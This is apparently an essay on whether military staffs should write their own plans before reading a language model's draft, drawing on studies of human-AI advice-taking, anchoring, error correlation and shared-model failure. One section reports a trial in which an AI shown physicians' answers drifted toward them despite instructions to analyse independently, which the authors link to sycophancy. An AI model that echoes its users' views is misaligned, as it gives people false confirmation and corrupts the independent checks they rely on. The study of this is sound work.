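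Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not talk to it. On average, person and AI together beat either alone, but they captured only 21% to 38% of the gain possible if they had always chosen correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, concludes that people cannot tell correct from incorrect AI advice well enough. Berger tested a remedy in which a human and an AI judge separately, their judgement is accepted if they agree, and a second person is brought in if they don't. This beat the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice, on all ten datasets.

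A headquarters could copy that arrangement by giving both drafts to an officer who wrote neither, so the tie-breaker would at least not be defending their own work. But it is easier to beat an advised human than to beat the model, and in the lopsided case the tie-breaker would still need to be right more than 97 times in 100.

Staffs may choose better than doctors do, at least on viability. A doctor has to judge a scan by eye, but an officer who doubts that a column has enough fuel can calculate it, and a wargame may show that a bridge can't take the traffic. How well a plan would do against an enemy is much harder to check, and the staffs' *c* for that question may be no better than the doctors'.

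Knowing when to overrule the model seems to depend on knowing something it doesn't. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) revisited an experiment in which people conversing with a language model had done better than both unaided people and the model alone. They found that a simple strategy of answering a question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise deferring to the model, could explain some of the success on factual questions. They expect this advantage to shrink as models know more. A staff using this strategy would trust its own engineers over the draft about a bridge they inspected yesterday, but would be slow to overrule the draft on a general feeling that the plan looks wrong.

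### Blending numbers

Parts of a plan are estimates, such as how long a march will take or how many launchers the enemy has. Here the staff doesn't have to choose between its own answer and the model's, because it can take a weighted average. Let the staff's errors have standard deviation σ_H and the model's σ_M, let ρ be the correlation between them, and assume that neither is consistently too high or too low. If the staff puts weight *w* on its own number and 1 − *w* on the model's, the variance of the blended estimate's error is

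$$w^2\sigma_H^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_M^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_M^2 - \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_M}$$

The numerator is zero when ρ = σ_M/σ_H, that is, when the correlation equals the model's error spread divided by the staff's. At that point the staff should put no weight on its own number at all. (With a still higher correlation the formula gives a negative weight, which means moving past the model's number, away from the staff's. In practice the sensible thing is to use the model's.)

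Say the staff's estimates of march times are typically off by 4 hours and the model's by 2. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the staff's estimate is 0.2, which reduces the typical error to about 1.8 hours. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the best weight is 0.125 and the typical error is about four minutes smaller than the model's alone, and at a correlation of 0.5 the best weight is zero.

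Pulling away adds far more error than that. When the staff answers first, *w* is one minus the weight of advice, so the ideal weight of advice in the uncorrelated case is 0.8. At the more usual 0.25, the typical error is about 3 hours, which is about an hour and a quarter more than with the ideal blend. Throwing away the staff's own estimate would add only about 12 minutes. Even averaging the two estimates equally, which feels fair, gives a typical error of 2.2 hours, which is worse than just using the model's number.

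These figures hold only if the model is twice as accurate as the staff. If the two were equally accurate, an even split would be right, and a staff that deferred completely would discard useful information.

### What does the staff know that the model doesn't?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical meaning to the correlation ρ, which seems too abstract for any headquarters to measure. In the paper's framework, a person and an AI each draw on part of a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. In these terms, the staff's best weight falls to zero when the staff has no clue that the language model lacks.

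Amin and colleagues focus mainly on people who don't notice the overlap. These people treat the AI's answer as independent confirmation, so they count the shared clues twice. Suppose a staff has read ten reports of equal value, and a model has read twenty and has background knowledge worth another ten. By Amin and colleagues' formula, a staff that double-counts will still beat the model alone if six of its ten reports are among the model's twenty, but will do worse than the model if seven are. In this example, the staff always does better with the model than without it.

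Other settings give worse results. If a person already knows more than half of what a weak AI knows and double-counts the shared information, they do worse with the AI than without it. Whatever the overlap, if the AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting, the AI alone eventually does better than the AI and the person together. Neither problem affects someone who allows for the overlap properly, because extra information can't hurt a person who uses it correctly.

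This is a mathematical model, and the person in it has an advantage over a real one because they know exactly how accurate the AI is and misjudge only the overlap. But the warning about agreement still applies to staffs. A language model and a staff usually start from the same order from higher headquarters and the same intelligence summary. If both conclude that the enemy will defend the northern ford, the same paragraph may have misled them both. The staff can add information the model never received, such as the commander's remark on the phone, the state of a battalion that has been fighting for a week, or what someone saw of the track when they drove down it that morning. The staff could also type this information into the model, which would usually be quicker than writing a rival plan around it.

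A similar limit applies to choosing between answers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that choose between or combine a person's and a machine's answers based on how confident each is. Above a critical level of correlated errors (errors that tend to fall on the same problems), no such rule can beat the better partner, according to the paper. In a test on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models labelling images, pairs below the critical level gained 4.2 percentage points over the better partner, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

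Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the critical level is exact only for partners barely better than chance, so a staff can't use it with a value of 97%. The theory also requires confidence to track accuracy, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that badly overconfident language models fall outside their assumptions. If a model writes up guesses and certainties in the same assured prose, the reviewer has little basis for telling them apart.

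### Why a staff can't average two plans

A staff has to combine two plans part by part, which is hard because the parts of a decent plan depend on one another. The fuel points suit the route, the route suits the hour of the attack, and the hour suits the artillery's timetable. A staff that keeps the model's route but uses its own artillery timetable may find the guns out of range when the leading battalion needs them, even if both original plans would have worked. The staff therefore has to check the merged plan from the beginning.

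Merging can also succeed on a problem where neither draft would have worked, for example when the model's plan is sound except for its fuel and the staff fixes that. The 98.4% ceiling doesn't apply here, because it assumes a reviewer who must take one draft or the other. Guo and colleagues' bounds exclude discussion that produces new answers.

Riedl and Weidmann have the most encouraging evidence for working this way. They analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5% right alone, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. Working with GPT-4o, people improved by about 24 points and did better than the model on its own. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, which they could not have done by merely copying its answers. The people who did best with the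 AI were not always the ones who did best alone, and those better at working out what information the AI had got more from it.

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from planning a brigade attack. But the contrast with the one-way experiments suggests that staffs might lose less by questioning a model about its draft than by accepting or rejecting the draft as it stands.

### Is planning a decision or a creation?

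*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve on a better machine, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within that average, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but 0.46 better than people alone when people were stronger. In one decision task cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

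This seems to support the case against resisting, because a staff with a better model is in the group that showed losses. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the losses came when people chose between given options, while tasks that involved creating something new showed gains. They suggest that creative work usually includes a lot of routine production, which a machine can take over while the person supplies the insight.

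Planning includes both creation and decision tasks. Developing a course of action is creation, because the staff has to come up with the possible attacks itself. Comparing courses of action and recommending one is a decision, and so is judging whether a paragraph of the model's draft is right. Turning an agreed concept into an order is mostly the routine production that Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind, and the brigade at Fort Polk used its software for this job. A staff that asks the model for a finished course of action and then debates whether to accept it has turned a creation task into a decision task, the kind in which combinations of people and AI have done badly.

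The older experiments mostly used simple prediction software, but the overall loss seems to persist with generative AI. It had disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as Recchia and colleagues point out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or 0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 54 experiments included the comparison that matters here, with the AI working alone. The AI outperformed people mostly on decision tasks, and on creation tasks they performed about equally.

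In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which suggests an alternative to having both draft the whole plan. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the improvement. But it fits the arithmetic above, in which a full second draft by the weaker partner mostly duplicates the stronger one's work.

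These averages may also understate how well people do with AI once they have had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 results and finds that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their answers turned out. In the studies that gave this feedback, people and AI performed somewhat better together, though the difference is tentative. Staffs could get such feedback in exercises if somebody ran the rejected draft as well as the chosen one.

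### What revising does to a better draft

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested something close to model-first drafting, using short stories instead of military plans. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories people did every stage, and for others GPT-4 Turbo did. For the rest, a person did one job, such as planning or revising, and the AI did the others. Separate readers rated the stories' creativity out of seven without knowing how they had been made.

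All-AI stories scored 5.10 and all-human stories 4.35. When people revised the AI's drafts, the stories averaged 4.54, the lowest of the mixed arrangements and much nearer the human level than the AI's. The drop is only suggestive, because the differences from the other arrangements were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The revisers cut and changed large parts of the drafts, though Li and colleagues had thought they might stick closely to them. When people only wrote comments and left the rewriting to the AI, the stories scored 5.33.

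Li and colleagues also measured how much stories written from the same prompt differed from one another, with higher scores meaning more variety. All-human stories scored 0.53 and all-AI stories 0.19. Stories scored 0.358 when a person wrote the plan and the AI did the rest, and 0.278 when a person wrote the first draft from an AI's plan. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to anchoring on the AI's plan. Anchoring may be part of the reason, but the first drafts in the two arrangements did not differ significantly in variety. The gap became clear only as the AI revised them, because the variety that came from a human plan held up better under revision than the variety that came from human prose.

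This experiment is limited evidence about military planning. The participants were paid volunteers writing a few hundred words of fiction with an old model, and they were told to be creative, which invites rewriting. Whether readers like a story is also very different from whether a brigade gets across a river, and a staff officer revising an order has, or should have, a reason for each change. Still, the usual worry is that people will passively accept whatever the model gives them. These participants didn't, and their stories appear to have been worse as a result. The experiment also suggests a simple precaution for a staff with a good model draft. They could write down what is wrong with it and have the model make the changes before anyone starts rewriting it by hand.

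### When some failures cost more than others

Everything so far has counted failures as if they were all equally bad. A commander might accept more frequent failures from the staff if the model's, though rarer, were catastrophic. With failure rates of 3% for the model and 52% for the staff, the staff's draft is preferable only if

$$0.03 \times \text{cost of a model failure} > 0.52 \times \text{cost of a staff failure}$$

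so the model's failures would have to be more than 17 times as costly on average (0.52/0.03 ≈ 17.3). If a failed staff plan typically delays the operation by a day, a failed model plan would have to delay it by two and a half weeks, or do equivalent harm.

That seemingly high bar can drop quickly once the staff tests plans before using them. A fault found in the wargame takes about an hour to deal with, but the same fault found halfway across a river can mean losing a battalion. Suppose the staff catches nine in ten of its own failures in time, because it knows which parts it was unsure of, but catches none of the model's, because they are subtle and the prose is smooth. Then 5.2% of staff plans and 3% of model plans fail in the field, and the model's failures need only be about 1.7 times as damaging as the staff's to cancel out its advantage. These detection rates are invented and deliberately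 hard on the model. Real rates would be worth measuring, because they could matter more to the choice than another few points of viability.

In the closer case, where the model's draft fails 30% of the time and the staff's fails 40%, the staff's draft is preferable if the model's failures do over a third more harm than the staff's, even if nobody catches any failures beforehand.

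## Does making the staff draft first lead to better use of the model?

Officers who have drafted their own plan first should notice more quickly that a model's draft leaves out a river or needs more fuel than the brigade has. But they may also defend their plan against a better one. In four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors who had first made a wrong diagnosis kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI's was right. Drafting first therefore helps a staff that would otherwise follow bad drafts, but harms one that already tends to reject good ones.

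### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

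In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4%, so they were about eleven times as likely to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected correct advice in 45.1%.

The 44% is probably much too high, though. It is 229 trials out of 516, and the researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched to it. The 516 seem to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, because 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, which comes to about 519 rounds. The advice would have been right in about 258 of the 516. Cadets who scored 77% in practice can hardly have been wrong at first in 229 of those 258, so in most of the 229 they must have been right already and had nothing to change.

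A rough correction is to assume that the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice. They would then have been wrong about 59 times when the AI was right, and they switched 29 times, or about half. They would have been right about 199 times when the AI was wrong, and they switched 20 times, or 10%. These figures are approximate because the test was harder than the practice. Even so, cadets seem to have rejected good advice about five times as readily as they followed bad advice.

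Kahn and colleagues think that military training, including training with AI, may explain why the cadets followed less bad advice than the civilians, though they say they can't prove it. The civilians also had more reason to defer, because they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, but the difference between the groups persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Officers who know how their software has performed may adjust their trust to match, without any rule about who drafts first.

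Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be as deadly as following a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

Israeli soldiers also seem to distrust machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The researchers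 found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to machines.

These experiments compare soldiers' trust in two sources, but they don't measure whether the soldiers' decisions were right. A soldier who turns down a strike has under-relied on the software only if the strike was justified. The setting was also artificial. Schneier posted the study's abstract on his blog in *AI for Military Support* (2026), and one reader asked whether soldiers behave differently when observed. The reader's question was prompted by press reports that Israeli operators had approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong.

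*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia with 81 trainee officers. They played the gunner of a remote weapon in twelve short video clips and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. But the trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could often see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

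Experts in other fields can be just as reluctant. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with help from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the help did not improve their readings, because they gave the AI's output too little weight.

So experiments give little support to the idea that soldiers do whatever a machine tells them. But all three military experiments tested identifying targets or deciding whether to shoot, and the advice was a single verdict or label. No one had to judge a plan. An officer can look again at a wing or a rifle, but a course of action runs to several pages, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine didn't mention it. Most of the models'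 failures in MA-Bench, the mission-analysis test, were omissions. The same cadets who judged aircraft well could plausibly trust a well-written order far too much.

### What a deadline does to judgement

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied expert judgement under time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had only ten seconds. When a staff sees the model's draft first, nobody knows what the staff would have written alone. The study's design partly solves this problem, because the experts had already given their own estimates but, after two weeks, no longer had them fresh in their minds to defend.

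The average weight of advice was 0.51, roughly twice the usual figure in studies of advice. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}| + |\text{final answer} - \text{advice}|}$$

This version overstates the AI's influence because it counts any change of mind as a move towards the AI. An expert who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's 60% and then answered 35% would score 5/(5 + 25), or about 0.17, despite having moved away from the advice. It also counts the small random differences that appear when people estimate the same image twice. The researchers also ran a regression, which takes account of direction, and it gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. So the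 experts probably did lean on the AI more when they were rushed.

Their average error still fell with the AI, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were rushed. The AI helped at least as much under pressure, even though it was badly wrong on about half of the images.

Some of the mistakes behind these averages were serious. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. Wrong advice from the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times, while right advice corrected a wrong answer 29 times. The harmful changes were no more frequent under the countdown, but the errors in those cases were larger, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. This suggests that a staff working to a deadline would improve most of its estimates by anchoring on a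 decent model, but would make a few much worse. Those few would matter most where a plan has a hard limit, such as the load a bridge can bear.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. In a headquarters, strong anchoring might therefore occur mainly among junior officers, though their own drafts may also be the weakest.

### Who should go first?

Unlike these studies, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, varied the order of work. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians, in small groups, to one of two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. Two graders scored the answers out of 19 without knowing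 how the physicians had produced them.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, whose procedure is close to staff-first drafting, 43 physicians answered with ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. They read its analysis and a comparison of that analysis with their answers, then kept or revised their answers.

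Physicians scored 75% before they had help from the AI, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section, but 90% according to the abstracts of both the paper and its preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The median score was 89.5%, which probably explains the discrepancy. Either figure rests on only 30 of the AI's answers, and neither group's score with AI help differed significantly from the AI's own.

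The physicians who answered first closed a little over half of the 12-point gap between themselves and the AI, while those who saw the AI's answer first closed about four-fifths. But the difference between the two groups was only 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so it could easily be chance. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

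The order mattered more for the decisions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable. The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Seeing the AI's analysis first seems to have led physicians to better answers without improving the reasoning they wrote down. A commander would want both the better answer and officers who can explain why it is better.

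Physicians in the AI-second group still benefited from reading the AI's analysis, which led them to improve their score on the actionable decisions in 52 cases and lower it in 12. They took about a minute longer per case than the AI-first group, on cases that lasted about eleven minutes, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Drafting a brigade plan independently would take far more than an extra minute.

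Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and the advantage on actionable decisions was one of several secondary results. The AI was also clearly better than the unaided physicians on these cases, so physicians were usually right to lean towards it. The result supports model-first drafting for a staff whose model also outperforms it on tidy written problems. It would be a mistake to extend it to a staff whose model is no better than its own officers.

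*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites less direct medical evidence, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. This suggests that a staff should have both the problem and the model's draft in front of it when it decides, but it doesn't show whether the staff should write its own draft before seeing the model's.

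### The model can anchor on the staff

The trial also found that the AI's answers matched the physicians' more often when it had seen theirs first. Physicians in the AI-second group gave the AI their own answers along with the case, and its instructions told it to do its own analysis before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked whether it had by comparing 29 cases from each group. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

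The AI had moved towards the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may come from training that rewards answers people like. The analysis was unplanned and used a small sample and an old model. Newer models may shift less, but the difference between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss.

A staff that pastes its draft into the model and asks for an alternative may therefore get back something close to its own plan. Suppose the officers plan to attack in the north, and the model, given their plan, also recommends the north. They have learned very little, but they may easily mistake the agreement for confirmation and become more confident in a plan that nobody has independently checked.

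This also complicates the comparison between the two groups of physicians. The AI-second group may have done worse on the actionable decisions because committing to an answer made them stubborn, or because the AI gave them a poorer second opinion. The trial can't separate these explanations. If the second explanation is correct, a staff can keep most of the benefit of drafting first by giving the model only the order and the intelligence, in a fresh session, and sharing the staff's draft only after the model has finished its own. This takes the officers no extra time, and the model can write its draft while they write theirs.

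The physicians who answered first were also less inclined to ask the AI questions. A third of them never wrote anything to it beyond the case and their answers, compared with 11% of those who saw its analysis first. They may have had less to ask, because their version of the software compared the two sets of answers automatically. Still, the most encouraging results for people working with a better model came from conversation, as Riedl and Weidmann found, so officers could benefit less from the model if a rule to draft first made them less curious about its draft.

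### What people do once they have committed

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested delayed advice on a simpler task, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Each participant saw all of its advice from the start in some blocks of trials, and in others saw some or all of it only later or on request. The delay made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three experiments.

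In half of the first experiment, the 80 participants could ask for the AI's answer, and did so in about 27% of those trials. When the AI was right, they were slightly less accurate than when they saw its answer every time. When it was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

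The last experiment is the closest to staff-first drafting, and its results are less clear-cut than that conclusion. In one of its three blocks, the 86 participants had to answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They rejected correct advice in 4.0% of trials, compared with 5.6% when the AI's answer was shown from the start, and followed wrong advice in 0.9%, compared with 2.1%.

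The arrangement couldn't catch a mistake that the person and the AI shared. In another 1.9% of trials, the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so nothing prompted them to look again. With these trials included, people were right 93.2% of the time when they committed first and about 92.3% when they saw the AI's answer at once. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

From the published percentages, we can calculate that *c*, the share of cases in which people picked the right answer when only one of the two was right, was about 68%. They needed about 64% to match the AI alone, so they narrowly beat it. The doctors that Campagner and colleagues studied picked the right answer in only about half of such cases, which was not enough to match their AI. One difference is that the face matchers were nearly as good as their AI, with about 88% of their first answers correct.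 They could also easily check a disagreement by looking at the photographs again.

Committing first left people wary. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. An officer who changes a plan on the model's advice may likewise feel uneasy about a good change, and so argue for it less firmly in front of the commander.

### How much scepticism a staff can afford

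A small extension of the arithmetic for choosing between two drafts shows when staff-first drafting pays. As before, *a* is the chance that the model's draft is viable and *b* the chance that the staff's is. Suppose that drafting first makes the staff less likely to accept a model draft that fails when its own plan would have worked, and call this reduction *x*. Suppose it also makes the staff more likely to discard a model draft that works in favour of a plan of its own that fails, and call this increase *y*. If the two drafts fail independently, the rule produces more viable plans only when

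$$b(1-a)\,x > a(1-b)\,y$$

With the DASH 3 figures of 97% and 48%, *x* has to be about 35 times as large as *y* for the rule to help. If the rule makes officers 20 percentage points less likely to accept a bad draft, the benefit disappears once they also become about 0.6 points more likely to throw away a good one. When the model's draft is viable 70% of the time and the staff's 60%, *x* has to be only about 1.6 times *y*. The same 20-point improvement would then help as long as officers became less than 13 points more likely to throw away a good draft.

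The hours that an independent draft takes are another reason against the rule. Nobody has measured *x* or *y* for a military staff, but the results of the two experiments on order differ in the direction the formula predicts. The physicians, whose AI was much better than they were, did slightly worse when they committed first. The face matchers, whose performance was close to their AI's, did slightly better when they committed first. Neither overall difference was statistically significant, and the tasks have little in common, so the results only hint that the formula is right.

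### Asking what the plan assumes

If the purpose of drafting first is to make officers think, there may be easier ways to do it. In a 2021 study of decisions about food, Buçinca and colleagues showed that people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice when the design forced them to stop and think than when it gave them explanations. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions, and surgeons and pilots have long used checklists in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues, reviewing the 2021 study, point out that people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

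Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans written by AI. In their experiment, 214 people used an AI for writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The AI first planned its steps and then wrote a draft. Before they could review the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. Others did both, and a control group did neither.

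The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing reported mental effort. The what-if questions reduced it less, although participants thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds seemed no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. A headquarters that chose its procedure by asking officers which questions they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

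These plans were instructions for writing a document, so they did not have to account for an enemy or limited fuel. Ghosh and colleagues also set out to measure over-reliance, and their research questions do not cover whether people also rejected more good drafts. Questions about assumptions could have the same side effect as delayed advice, since people who are told to look for weaknesses will probably find some. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can reduce over-reliance, but not whether they reduce errors overall.

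There is still good reason to think they would suit a staff. Suppose a model's draft sends the main effort across a bridge at four in the morning. The officers are asked what must be true for this to work. They write down that the bridge can carry tanks, that the engineers will clear the approach by midnight, and that the enemy's reserve is at least two hours away. The engineers can settle the first two points by radio, and the intelligence officer can give an opinion on the third. This might take fifteen minutes, while a second draft would take an hour or more.

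Questions of this kind may also uncover omissions, which are the hardest faults to see in a fluent draft. Asking what the order takes for granted makes an officer think about what is missing, such as who guards the bridge after the tanks have crossed, whereas an officer reading for errors checks only what is written. The two kinds of question did not combine well, so a staff would probably do better to ask about assumptions first and leave the what-ifs for the wargame, when it works through what the enemy might do.

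### When to draft first

Staff-first drafting is most likely to help when the officers are about as good as the model and know things that it doesn't. An example would be gunners and engineers planning in their own fields with a general-purpose language model, on ground they have walked. They need enough time to write a proper draft, and they should keep it away from the model until the model has written its own. (Drafting also gives officers practice, which is a separate reason to do it.)

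As the model's lead over the staff grows, drafting first increasingly means that the staff avoids a few bad plans but gives up a larger number of good ones. Crews like those in DASH 3, who were outside their field and short of time, would have done better to start from the best tool's plan and spend the hour checking it. Time pressure would probably still have led them to accept the plan's mistakes along with its strengths, so checks on hard limits such as fuel and bridge loads would have to be compulsory.

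For most hurried staffs, questioning the model's assumptions looks like a better default than writing a full rival draft. It takes minutes and doesn't leave officers with a plan of their own to defend. But there is little evidence for it, and officers who have read only the model's plan may list its assumptions without ever thinking of an alternative, such as attacking from the other side of the valley. To bring out such alternatives, a commander could ask each officer to write two or three lines before reading the model's draft on where they would put the main effort and why.

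## What happens when many headquarters share one model's mistakes?

A staff that starts from a good model draft improves its own chances of success. But if many staffs in an army start from the same model, they may share its mistakes, and their plans may all fail at the same time.

Suppose ten headquarters each plan one part of a campaign, with the DASH 3 failure rates of 52% for a staff's own plan and 3% for a model's. If the staffs write their own plans and these fail independently, 5.2 plans fail on average, and all ten fail about 0.14% of the time (0.52¹⁰ ≈ 0.0014). If all ten headquarters use the same model, and its plans either all fail or all succeed, only 0.3 plans fail on average, but all ten fail 3% of the time, about 21 times as often.

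Whether that is worse depends on how many of the ten plans have to work. The table shows the probability that enough of them do, first with the DASH 3 figures and then with success rates of 70% for the model and 60% for the staffs.

| Plans that must work | Staffs at 48% | Shared model at 97% | Staffs at 60% | Shared model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.9% | 97% | 99.99% | 70% |
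| At least 2 | 98.5% | 97% | 99.8% | 70% |
| At least 3 | 93.0% | 97% | 98.8% | 70% |
| At least 5 | 57.3% | 97% | 83.4% | 70% |
| At least 6 | 32.9% | 97% | 63.3% | 70% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 97% | 0.6% | 70% |

With the DASH 3 figures, the staffs do better than the shared model only when one or two successes are enough. That might be so if ten brigades each try to cross a river and the corps needs a single bridgehead, or if ten units look for a way to get supplies into a besieged town. The shared model is far better for a defensive line that breaks if any one sector gives way. A commander's reserve that can rescue three failed brigades but not ten couldn't make up for a failure of the shared model, but it would rarely save the staffs' campaign either, because there is only a 14% chance that three or fewer of their plans would fail.

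The shared model is also worse when losing everything at once does far more damage than ten separate losses, as it might if the ten headquarters ran a country's whole air defence. On the DASH 3 figures, a total failure would have to do as much extra harm as about 170 failed plans to cancel out the model's better average. If the success rates were 70% for the model and 60% for the staffs, the extra harm would only have to equal a little more than three failed plans. Shared failure is therefore a much stronger objection when the model is slightly better than the staffs than when it is far better.

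Both sides of the comparison rest on extreme assumptions. The model's failures would not all coincide, because ten headquarters face different ground and give it different orders. Officers who went to the same schools also don't fail independently. The answer depends on how strongly errors are correlated on each side.

### How many opinions are ten copies worth?

Suppose a corps commander asks ten headquarters whether the enemy will counter-attack from the east, and all ten say yes. If the opinions are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, then averaging *N* of them reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent opinions:

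$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

Ten opinions count as ten when *r* is 0 and as one when *r* is 1. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 the opinions never count as more than two.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, and using forty copies made no real difference.

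Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. Developers of commercial models use similar training, so the problem probably isn't confined to small models. But the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation.

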